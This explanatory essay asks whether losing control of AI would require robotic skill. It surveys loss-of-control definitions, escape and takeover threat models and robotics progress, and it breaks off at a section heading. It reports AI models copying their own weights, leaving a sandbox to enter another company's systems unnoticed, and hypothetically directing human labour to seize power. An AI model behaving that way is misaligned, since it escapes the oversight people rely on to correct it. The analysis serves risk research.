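# Does Loss of Control over AI Require Physical and Robotic Competence?

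## What does it mean to say that loss of control requires physical competence?

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Researchers and governments study it as a possible consequence of building very capable AI, and they disagree widely about how likely it is. The worry is about large models that write software, reason and plan. AI has advanced much faster at that kind of work than at handling ordinary objects through robots, which raises the question of whether an AI would have to be good at physical work before people could lose control of it.

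Some people argue that an AI without physical abilities cannot take over, because power rests on work done by electricians, soldiers and lorry drivers, who can stop doing it. That work includes keeping the AI itself switched on. Others reply that rulers and crime bosses rarely do the physical work themselves. A dictator can command an army without firing a shot, provided that other people carry out the orders. Both sides tend to treat "loss of control" and "physical competence" as single things, but each term covers several.

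### What the official definitions cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, defines it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Neither definition mentions a body, a robot or physical harm.

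Some definitions of loss of control are much easier to meet. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a Senate bill of September 2025 that counts an AI as out of control when, among other things, it behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. A misbehaving chatbot might meet that standard without any physical competence. The disagreement about physical competence concerns only the severe cases covered by the RAND and international definitions.

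The same publications list the abilities that such a case would require. Bengio and colleagues give seven, none of them physical: acting autonomously on plans, deception, inferring what other people believe and want, awareness of its own situation (such as knowing that it is being tested), evading oversight, persuasion, and making and maintaining copies of itself. Somani and colleagues name deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs that researchers have already seen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators, none of which involves robotics. One of these, unauthorised acquisition of resources, includes recruiting human assistance, which is the closest any of the lists comes to physical labour.

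The omission of robotics from these lists is only weak evidence that it is unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive and report that experts disagree about which combination of abilities, or what level of them, would suffice. Somani and colleagues also find no clear consensus. The lists lean towards behaviour that evaluators can test in a language model, so robotics may be missing because it falls outside those tests or because it is unnecessary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sets capabilities aside, arguing that researchers understand their role too poorly, and focuses on where and how people deploy an AI.

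The physical world affects loss of control through the environment in which an AI is deployed. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control requires three factors: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that offers the opportunity. They describe the environment by how critical the connected systems are (an energy grid, say), the channels through which the AI can affect the world, and what it has permission to do. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts their definition and asks what an uncontrolled AI would depend on to survive. He names data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and power supply. He argues that all five are necessary for survival at global scale, but that some of them would be enough in one locality or region. So an author can leave robotics out of the definition of loss of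 control and still think that robots greatly affect how far it goes.

### Three outcomes

"Extremely costly or impossible" covers very different situations, and they make different physical demands.

The weakest form of loss of control is escape, in which copies of an AI keep running where their developers cannot stop them. To escape, an AI would have to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other computers, obtain computing power and avoid discovery. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights to new servers. In early 2026, they also reported that models could not reliably complete other steps, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. Those obstacles are administrative. The computers need power and repair, but people already supply both for their own reasons.

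The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes several cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI models broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems without anyone's specific authorisation. In one, OpenAI models left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judges from the available evidence that OpenAI did not know about this for roughly a week. Such an incident becomes escape only if the developer still cannot stop the copies after finding out.

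Takeover is the middle outcome, in which AI systems hold lasting power over human institutions while people are still alive and may still be needed. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways this could disempower people. Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes finding food and shelter and forming social connections. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. One can occur without another. Bales notes that an AI that grew rich and hired people might direct a great deal of human labour without much curtailing their day-to-day lives. Such an outcome involves plenty of physical work, which people do.

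The strongest outcome is self-sufficient AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines this as AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. She says AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would also cause their own collapse. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

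Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, reached a similar requirement from a more sceptical starting point. His team tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he reports that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the key physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Two of the four concern the physical world. This finding isn't evidence that takeover needs the same four things, because the team considered only complete extinction and excluded even the collapse of society.

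### Three meanings of physical competence

The phrase "physical competence" also covers several different things. One is motor skill, the ability to move a body or a tool well. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives the example of picking up an object without crushing it, which takes exactly the right amount of force. He and Cotra disagree about whether today's humanoid robots fall short mainly in their bodies or in their brains. Cotra suspects the brains are the main problem, while Lee points to the hands and to machines that wear out and need costly repair.

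Knowing how to do physical work is different from being able to do it. A retired surgeon with a tremor may know exactly how an operation should go but no longer be able to perform it. AI models have learned from many manuals and textbooks, but some of what workers know is tacit, meaning nobody has fully written it down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories.

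Physical competence can also mean access to actuators, the devices that turn a signal into physical action, such as motors, valves, vehicles and robot arms. An AI needs only a connection to a motorised valve and the authority (or a stolen password) to command it in order to open it, without any dexterity. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) compare the world's robots to the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be AI, and warn that millions of robots might be one software update away from serving an adversary. They treat loss of control as a risk that purely virtual agents already pose, and expect robots to make its consequences larger.

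An AI may have any of these without the others. If it talks a technician through a repair by telephone, it supplies the knowledge and the technician does the manual work. If it hijacks a delivery robot, it gains access, but the skill may come from the robot's own software. Physical competence in the strict sense is the ability to get physical work done through machines that the AI itself operates, which takes more than knowing how the work is done or directing people to do it.

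### The protective argument

With the terms apart, the view that weak robotics protects people comes down to four premises:

1. The outcome in question needs certain physical work.
2. Only machines run by the AI could do that work for it.
3. AI cannot run such machines well enough.
4. This will stay true for long enough to matter.

If all four premises hold, people are safe from that outcome for as long as the gap lasts. But the premises must all hold for the same outcome. Showing that self-sufficient AI needs miners and chip factories does not show that takeover is out of reach. Since the argument depends on every premise, its critics can attack different ones without agreeing with each other.

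Critics who have escape in mind usually reject premise 1, saying that escape needs hardly any physical work beyond what people are already doing. The reply about rulers and crime bosses is that the work is necessary, but an AI could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people into doing it, which would make premise 2 false. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a partly similar answer to the objection that AI has no body. Bales gives two reasons why an AI might want power over people: to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. The reply doesn't work for self-sufficient AI, which by definition does without human labour.

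Moravec's paradox supports premise 3. It is the observation that perception and movement are often harder for machines than tasks that people find difficult, such as chess. One reply to the premise is that robots are improving and are more capable than it implies. The other is that networked computers already control much of the machinery that matters, so an AI would need to send commands but would not need any dexterity of its own.

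Whether the delay in premise 4 is "long enough" depends on what it is for. A gap of ten years could be very valuable if people use it to build safeguards, but it is worth much less once an AI is in charge. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, argues that an AI that people had lost control of would be in no hurry, since they would probably not regain control. To protect people from an AI that can wait, the gap would have to last indefinitely.

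Refuting a premise would show only that clumsy robots do not prevent loss of control. It would not show that loss of control will happen, because the AI would still need the propensity and the opportunity that Bengio and colleagues describe.

### Which AI, and which people?

How plausible each premise looks depends on how capable an AI the writer imagines. Many copies of an AI at about the level of a human expert could work quickly, share what they learn and earn money, but they would have to rely on tools that exist or that skilled people could develop. An AI far beyond human ability might invent its own. Ajeya Cotra can imagine such systems directing people and robots in laboratories until they produced small, self-replicating, partly biological machines, which would make humanoid robots unnecessary. Lee grants that smart enough AI would probably figure something out, but thinks that it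 could take decades. Cotra also describes a more extreme stage, at which people would be "worse than useless" in any measurable physical contest and every country would rely on a fully automated military. Takeover would then be trivial, but only because the AI would already have every physical ability that it is assumed to lack in the protective argument.

Bales also allows for AI systems that are strong in the abilities that let them seize power but weak in others, so that they still benefit from human labour.

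How much physical competence an AI needs also depends on how people respond. If they notice an attempted takeover and resist, they can try to shut the system down, and Bales adds that they could use their own AI systems or ally with rival ones. Gruetzemacher plans for responses that escalate from isolating parts of a network to shutting down power supplies, which would do catastrophic damage to society. An AI facing such resistance has to protect its hardware and perhaps replace workers who walk out. But people may not notice, as OpenAI apparently did not for about a week, or they may see no reason to object. The AI also would not have to overpower anyone in some cases Gruetzemacher includes, where a society has relied on AI for so long that it has lost the skills to do without it, or cannot agree to switch it off.

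Several of the works above differ on exactly these points:

| Work | Outcome in view | AI assumed | People assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer in Scientific American | Death of every human | Sets out to cause extinction, with any tool it might hypothetically obtain | Adapt, disperse and isolate themselves |
| Bales | Disempowerment | Numerous, better than people in many fields, embedded in armies and economies | May retaliate, form alliances or trade |
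| Cotra and Lee, main question | Self-sufficient AI | Joined to robots, mines and factories | All dead |
| Cotra and Lee, weaker case | A society run by AI | Has the knowledge but lacks robots as able as people | Alive and willing to obey |

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the AI has control of robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. The exercise can show how a government might respond to such an AI, but it cannot be evidence on premise 3 because the scenario assumes how the AI gains control of this equipment.

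Much apparent disagreement comes from differences of this kind. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI much sooner than Lee does, but they are closer on the weaker case. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told. He also accepts that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if robots handled most of the work. Lee also does not believe people would put up with it, but that is a prediction about obedience and depends little on the state of robotics.

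## Why is physical skill harder for AI than reasoning and software?

The view that weak robotics protects people assumes that AI cannot run machines well enough to do its own physical work. The best-known reason to believe this is Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. For example, it is harder to make a robot pick up a chess piece than to make it choose a good move.

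Moravec explained this by evolution. He thought the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience surviving in the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people see and move so well that they don't notice how hard it is. He held that reasoning isn't very hard in itself, but feels hard because people are still poor at it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reprints Moravec's observation and explanation in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He objects that nobody has ever tested the observation, and he finds the explanation dubious.

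### The evolutionary explanation

The age of a skill can't be the whole explanation. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have helped an animal survive and reproduce. Communicating well is little use among animals that communicate badly, so selection for better communication was weak. Seeing and moving meet both conditions.

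The human genome is too small to store these skills directly. Erdil estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store, while the genome holds about 400 megabytes. Genes can therefore specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but each child still has to learn to grasp a cup. On this account, people inherit an excellent learning system, along with the eyes and hands it learns to use.

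Robots don't seem to lack computing power. Erdil estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30, which gives a total of 10^23 to 10^25 operations. By mid-2025, several robot models in a dataset from the research group Epoch AI had used that much computing power in training, though most of it went into learning from text and images. They were still much clumsier than people. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks.

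Erdil also explains why people misjudge the difficulty. They tend to rate a task as hard when the best performers far outdo everyone else. A top mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, but people differ much less in skills that evolution has refined, so those skills look easy. In December 2024, he therefore predicted that AI would take over research mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. AI has so far advanced in roughly that order. But Erdil also based his prediction on the vast amount of code online, so its success doesn't show that evolution explains the order.

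The evolutionary account does worse at predicting which physical skills machines would learn first. Vision and the ability to navigate rough ground evolved long before skilled hands. Yet *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots on fourteen tasks and found navigation already in commercial use, while most handling and assembly remained in the laboratory. Machines have acquired much of the perception and mobility that Moravec wrote about. The main skill they lack is dexterous manipulation, the ability to grasp, turn and assemble varied objects with controlled force.

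### Data, practice and checking

Roboticists today tend to attribute the gap to how machines learn, and many point to a shortage of data. Language models learn from trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) that people wrote for other reasons. No comparable record exists of the movements and forces involved in physical work, so robotics companies have to make one. Typically, a person operates a robot by remote control and repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, reports that the start-up Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year. The company used the data to train its first robot foundation model, a large neural network that learns from many robots and tasks and turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

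The data available for training robots is tiny compared with the text available to a language model, but a one-year-old child has been awake for only about 4,000 hours. Scarce data holds robots back partly because they learn much less from each hour than children do.

Epoch AI found that in August 2025 the largest manipulation models used about 1% of the computing power that went into leading models in other fields. Many of these robot models came from companies that also build the much larger models, so Epoch AI infers that the companies could not make good use of more computing power for robots, probably because of scarce data and limited hardware. It bases the claim about data on the opinions of robotics experts, which are weaker evidence than an experiment. However, Sartor and Thompson (2024) pooled 327 papers and found that robot models do improve with more data, larger size and more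 computing power. It Can Think estimates that collecting enough data for a general robot model would cost about $1 billion over a year. If the quantity of data were the only obstacle, a large company could pay to remove it.

Practice is also slow. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. A robot practising with real eggs works at ordinary speed, and someone has to clean up the ones it breaks. Research has the same problem. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* says that robotics researchers need expensive trials in the real world, whereas AI researchers can test new methods entirely on a computer.

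Robots can do some of this practice in simulation, but Jang (2024), who works on humanoid robots, wrote that simulations were not accurate enough to model many real-world phenomena. Rivière and Denain report that simulated training carries over to reality more reliably for navigation than for manipulation. In Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, a robotics executive says that dancing is simpler for a robot than most other tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently when a robot picks them up. The difficulty of practice therefore explains why robots learned to move around before they learned to use their hands, which the age of a skill does not explain.

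Another difficulty is checking the result. A programmer can write automatic tests for code, but deciding whether a kitchen is clean enough takes judgement. Jang thought that this made robots hard to improve, because developers need a clear measure of success to train towards. Narayanan describes the same difficulty in law, where an AI cannot write millions of arguments and find out at once which are good. Some physical failures, however, are easy to detect, such as a robot falling over. Ease of checking therefore helps to explain why AI improved so fast at mathematics and code, but it does not separate mental work from physical work.

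### Reliability

Small mistakes often matter more in physical work. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Long jobs make this worse. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a job of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Errors compound for language models too, but a model can often undo a bad edit and try again.

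Self-driving cars show how long it can take to reach the necessary standard. According to Understanding AI, the head of Google's self-driving project hoped in 2015 that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. About ten years later, Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, had robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody could yet buy a fully self-driving car.

But customers and regulators set much of that standard. Companies keep heavy walking robots away from workers because a falling robot could injure someone. An AI outside human control might not care about injuries or broken dishes, so it could find uses for robots that no company would sell. It would still need very reliable robots for work such as keeping a chip factory running.

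### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led humanoid research at MIT and whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks much of the industry is collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises Figure and Tesla for planning to train humanoid robots on video of people doing manual tasks. He argues that video alone cannot teach dexterity because human hands depend so heavily on touch.

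Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded at transcribing speech, labelling images and writing text after engineers had worked out how to present the data in each case, although people often describe these systems as having learned everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering. Image systems use a structure, based on studies of animal brains, that keeps neighbouring pixels together and recognises a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Language models start with text that a separate program has broken into tokens. People had also spent a long time developing ways to record sounds, pictures and words and reproduce them elsewhere. They have no such technology for touch, so nobody can record how a wet plate feels and play the sensation back on someone else's hand.

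Touch is also complicated. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fumbles with the matches, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. Brooks thinks robots will need a better sense of touch than any laboratory has built. People who control robots remotely to produce training data also feel little or nothing of what the robot touches.

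Brooks also doubts the learning method. Developers usually train a robot to map its current sensor readings directly to its next movement. Brooks suspects that people follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go, which would mean that robots have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He expects it to be more than ten years before anyone profits from humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Brooks has a stake in this, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and he says investors have asked him why it isn't building humanoids. He also calls his selection of touch research "somewhat random".

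The match videos don't show that touch is essential. The woman did light the match, and she had suddenly lost sensations she had relied on all her life. A commenter on the essay argued that a machine could learn the same task from different inputs, such as infrared or ultrasound. Many self-driving cars similarly supplement their cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and has no human equivalent. Brooks replied that he had no objection to other sensors and was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. Another commenter mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she could not do many factory jobs, and that people need touch to find things in a pocket they can't see into.

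*It Can Think* disagrees with Brooks's conclusion and says robotics companies already know about the problem. Figure's newer robot has touch sensors in its hands, and 1X's humanoid can measure forces through the artificial tendons that move it. Cameras on the hands can show the inside of a cupboard and detect when an object changes shape.

These replies deal better with the missing sensors than with the missing data. *It Can Think* concedes that a remote operator cannot easily feel what the robot touches, so the operator's demonstrations make little use of touch. It suggests reinforcement learning as a remedy, in which the robot improves by trial and error and can use its own touch readings. But that brings back the difficulty of physical practice.

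Robots have since managed some tasks that seem to require touch. Rivière and Denain describe one that turned a key in a lock without force sensing, though it was about five times slower than a person and had probably trained on those locks. For some tasks, touch seems very helpful but not strictly necessary. A robot that matched a factory worker's speed and range of tasks without touch would be much stronger evidence against Brooks.

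### Is the paradox a law?

To test Moravec's paradox, Narayanan says, someone would have to measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI. But researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices. If the sample leaves these out, most of the remaining tasks will be hard for one and easy for the other, so the paradox will appear to be true. Narayanan concludes that the paradox mainly describes what AI researchers find worth working on. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* attributes part of the gap between AI and robotics to robotics having fewer people and less money.

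This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law, but it doesn't make today's robots any more capable. An AI that had to replace a pump would need particular skills, and its success at noughts and crosses wouldn't show whether it had them.

Narayanan's criticism matters more for predictions. People used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012, AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects, once researchers trained neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the ideas behind this breakthrough predated Moravec's book. Anyone who used the paradox in 2011 to predict that machines would keep seeing badly would soon have been wrong. Narayanan thinks robotics could have an equally unexpected breakthrough, and calls it "false comfort" to assume otherwise. He also expects society to have time to react, because new technologies spread slowly. Factories,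 for example, took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity.

### Brains or bodies?

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether software or hardware is holding robots back. If control software is the main weakness, an AI breakthrough could quickly improve existing robots, since companies can copy better software to many machines at little cost. If the main weakness is in hands, batteries or durability, someone has to design and build better machines first.

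If a person can do a job by remotely controlling a robot but the robot's own software cannot, the robot's hardware must be good enough for that job. Tesla's humanoids served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people operating them remotely, and Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was adequate but the software was not. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* also attributes the problem to software, arguing that machines lack the physical intuition people gain from experience.

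Other cases suggest that hardware is also a limit. In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that let a person control a humanoid's whole body. The control worked well, but the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes. The company Agility Robotics found that some of its robots fell when they crouched, because a circuit board had gradually bent over thousands of steps and a cable came loose. Rivière and Denain put the endurance of the best four-legged robots at two hours. According to Brooks, the most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, and nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Updating the robots' software could not fix these faults, though better AI might help engineers to fix them.

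A robot's software and hardware also affect each other. Software cannot learn from sensations that the robot's hand can't measure, but good software can make up for simple hands in some jobs. Folding towels, for example, takes only a pinching grip, and the robot can check the result with its cameras. Software is probably the main obstacle for short tasks that people can already do by operating a robot, while hardware matters more for fine assembly or a full day's work.

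Rapid improvement is most plausible for jobs that existing robot bodies can physically do. Epoch AI points out that companies already have the computing power to train much larger robot models, and that progress could speed up if data and hardware were no longer limiting it.

Moravec's paradox describes a gap between AI's physical skill and its reasoning, which has lasted so far and is still wide for work that needs skilled hands. The paradox is not a good reason to expect the gap to last, because the obstacles are mostly engineering problems that people are spending heavily to solve. People may not be safe in the meantime either, since an AI might get physical work done without any dexterity of its own.

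## What can robots do today, and how many are there?

By late 2026, robots could do many kinds of physical work in places arranged to suit them, but far less in unfamiliar places. A single robot model may succeed at one task every time and never at another. Companies can hide this in demonstration videos by filming until the robot succeeds. Tests that count failures give a better idea of how much work an AI could do through machines it operates itself.

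### How a robot foundation model works

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put a plate on the stove. The model divides the camera picture into small patches and the instruction into tokens, and converts both into numbers. A network already trained on web pictures and text links the word "plate" to the right part of the picture. The next stage produces a movement command, which for a typical arm consists of seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how it turns, and one for how far it opens. Ordinary control software turns these into motor currents, the cameras take another picture, and the cycle repeats.

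Developers have two main ways of producing the seven numbers. One is to treat movement like text, dividing each motion into small steps, giving every step its own token, and training the model to predict the next token. The DeepCybo team's *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes such a model. The other is flow matching, which Physical Intelligence uses in π0.5, according to Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab on robot safety.

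Flow matching starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement. During training, the developer takes a demonstrated movement *a* and a set of random numbers *z*, and blends them:

x = (1 − t)z + ta, where t lies between 0 and 1.

The model receives the blend, the value of t, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict *a − z*, the direction from the random numbers to the movement. To act, the robot starts with new random numbers at t = 0 and adjusts them in several small steps in the predicted direction until t = 1. Flow matching suits tasks that people do in more than one way. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that averages their movements will knock the cup over, whereas flow matching tends to produce a movement round one side.

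Robots need a specialised model for movement partly because large language models are too slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the language models tested produce only one every two and a half to five seconds. The most advanced systems therefore use a language model to plan and a VLA to move the robot, according to *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025).

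### How developers train one

A VLA learns mainly by imitation. The developer adjusts the model until it can predict, from the camera images, the next movement of the person operating the robot. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that AgiBot, a humanoid maker in Shanghai, has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" for recording demonstrations, which includes a mock convenience store. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, pays people to wear sensors while they work. It also cleans customers' homes, and the first visit is free because a new home provides new data.

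Because demonstrations are scarce, developers also train models on other data. Alt and colleagues report that 97.6% of π0.5's training examples came from sources such as other kinds of robot, web images paired with questions, and labels written by people. They credit the whole mixture, not just the web data, for the model's ability to work in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data.

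Video of people is another source of training data. An earlier version of the DeepCybo model, described in *PhysBrain* (2025), learned about physical tasks from first-person video. It then succeeded at 67.4% of attempts on SimplerEnv, a simulated test of robot arms, while a rival trained on a lot of robot data scored 67.6%. This is weak evidence against Brooks's view that video is the wrong data, because simulated tasks with a simple gripper hardly test touch.

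Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, says training in simulation usually produces a "blind gymnast", a robot that performs a practised routine superbly until it meets an unexpected obstacle such as a kerb. Some developers now randomise the obstacles in the simulation. Others train robots inside world models, which are AI systems that generate an interactive video of a scene, but these models do poorly on situations missing from their training data.

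A robot trained only by imitation gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can provide some of that practice. The robot attempts a task and receives a score, and the developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Real robots often need a person to step in. Hindustan Times notes that an operator can take over remotely when a robot reaches a difficult point, and that the robot can learn from the operator's actions.

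### Familiar tasks and new ones

Robot models now score very well on tasks they have trained for. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) reports an average success rate of 93.5% on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, such as stacking objects and passing them from hand to hand. The model never failed on 15 of the tasks. Varying the scene barely lowered its score, and competing models scored almost as high, so RoboTwin no longer separates the best models very well.

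A 93.5% success rate is still low for a job. A robot that attempted the task 300 times a day would fail about 20 times, and someone would have to sort out each failure. The success rate also doesn't show how long the robot took.

Scores fall sharply when the task is new. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports an independent test of π0.5, apparently in simulation. On tasks the model had trained for, it took meat off a grill and placed a wine bottle in a rack every time, and closed a jar 87% of the time, but it never fit a piece onto a square peg or put a shape into a shape sorter. On tasks it had not trained for, it succeeded 24% of the time on average, and could close a microwave but not a laptop lid.

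That result is compatible with π0.5's success in unfamiliar homes, where the rooms were new but the chores were of a kind the model had learned. A robot can adapt to a new kitchen and still be unable to do a job that nobody has shown it. The simulated test may also understate the model's ability, because Physical Intelligence built it for real robots.

*GAE* (2025) attributes the drop to training data with too little variety. VLAs trained on such data tend to memorise particular paths through space, so they perform worse when the camera angle is new or an object is unfamiliar. The paper presents a model meant to fix this, so its authors have a reason to stress the problem, but the π0.5 figures are consistent with their explanation.

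AI is more advanced at understanding a physical scene than at acting in it. *PhysBrain 1.5* averages 72.5 across 28 tests of understanding physical scenes, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading general model. The DeepCybo team's report gives only examples of the model's ability to produce movements.

### Language models that operate robots

An AI that escaped human control would probably be a general language model, so it matters how well such models can use a robot that someone else has built. Anthropic has run several experiments on this. It makes some of the models it tested, but it publishes their failures in detail.

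In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them roboticists, tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The organisers randomly assigned four to a team that could use Claude, Anthropic's model, and four to a team that could not. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where the other team struggled so long that the organisers gave them a hint. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously. With only two teams, one person's performance could have changed the result, and people who used Claude every day may have done unusually badly without it.

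In the first experiment, in August 2025, the best Claude model could not even connect to the robot dog without help. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, the same programming tasks. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. But Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball but pushed the ball with poor control. People had managed this part with a hand controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did it.

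*Butter-Bench* instead tests how well language models make decisions for a household robot. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real-world jobs, put the models in charge of a TurtleBot 4, which DIGITIMES describes as a robot on an iRobot mobile base. The tests covered searching, planning a route and dealing with people. In October 2025, the best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Models with extra training in physical reasoning did no better. All six models tested are now out of date, so the gap may have changed.

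Berman and colleagues compared ways of connecting a language model to a robot, mostly in simulation. When models controlled a robot arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of simple kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The simulator made the test easier by pausing while the model decided what to do. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

The models did much better when they could give instructions to an existing VLA. On 40 familiar tasks, though, every language model made the VLA perform worse than it did alone, usually by overriding good movements. On three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all alone, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a significant share with the VLA's help. Without a VLA, adding a movable marker that reported which object lay under it, and how far away, raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from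 6% to 32%.

When the models controlled a real robot dog, their main weakness was losing track of where it was. None could complete one lap of an office corridor, which would take a person a minute or two to walk. One model saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass.

Drones seem to be easier. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs tested 15 models on finding a particular person in an office and following them with a slow drone, a job that resembles surveillance. Andon's staff first used coding agents to help write software for each of the job's five parts, and took that software's performance as the standard. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met the standard on four parts and reached about 47% of it on the fifth, building a 3D model of the office from video. Its average performance met the standard on only three parts, but Anthropic estimates that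 models become consistent about six months after their first success. In a real flight, Claude Fable 5 followed a person more closely than Andon's software did, but it also flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

These experiments suggest that an AI's physical ability depends heavily on the software that comes with the machine. Companies sell robot dogs and drones with controllers that already handle balance or flight, and a language model can often use these controllers through ordinary code. To handle objects, the model needs a good VLA, and even good ones still fail at most new tasks. Newer models may do better than these figures imply. *Hindustan Times* reports that Astra, when connected to a robot arm, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, but a single painting doesn't show how often it fails.

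### Measuring physical work by its length

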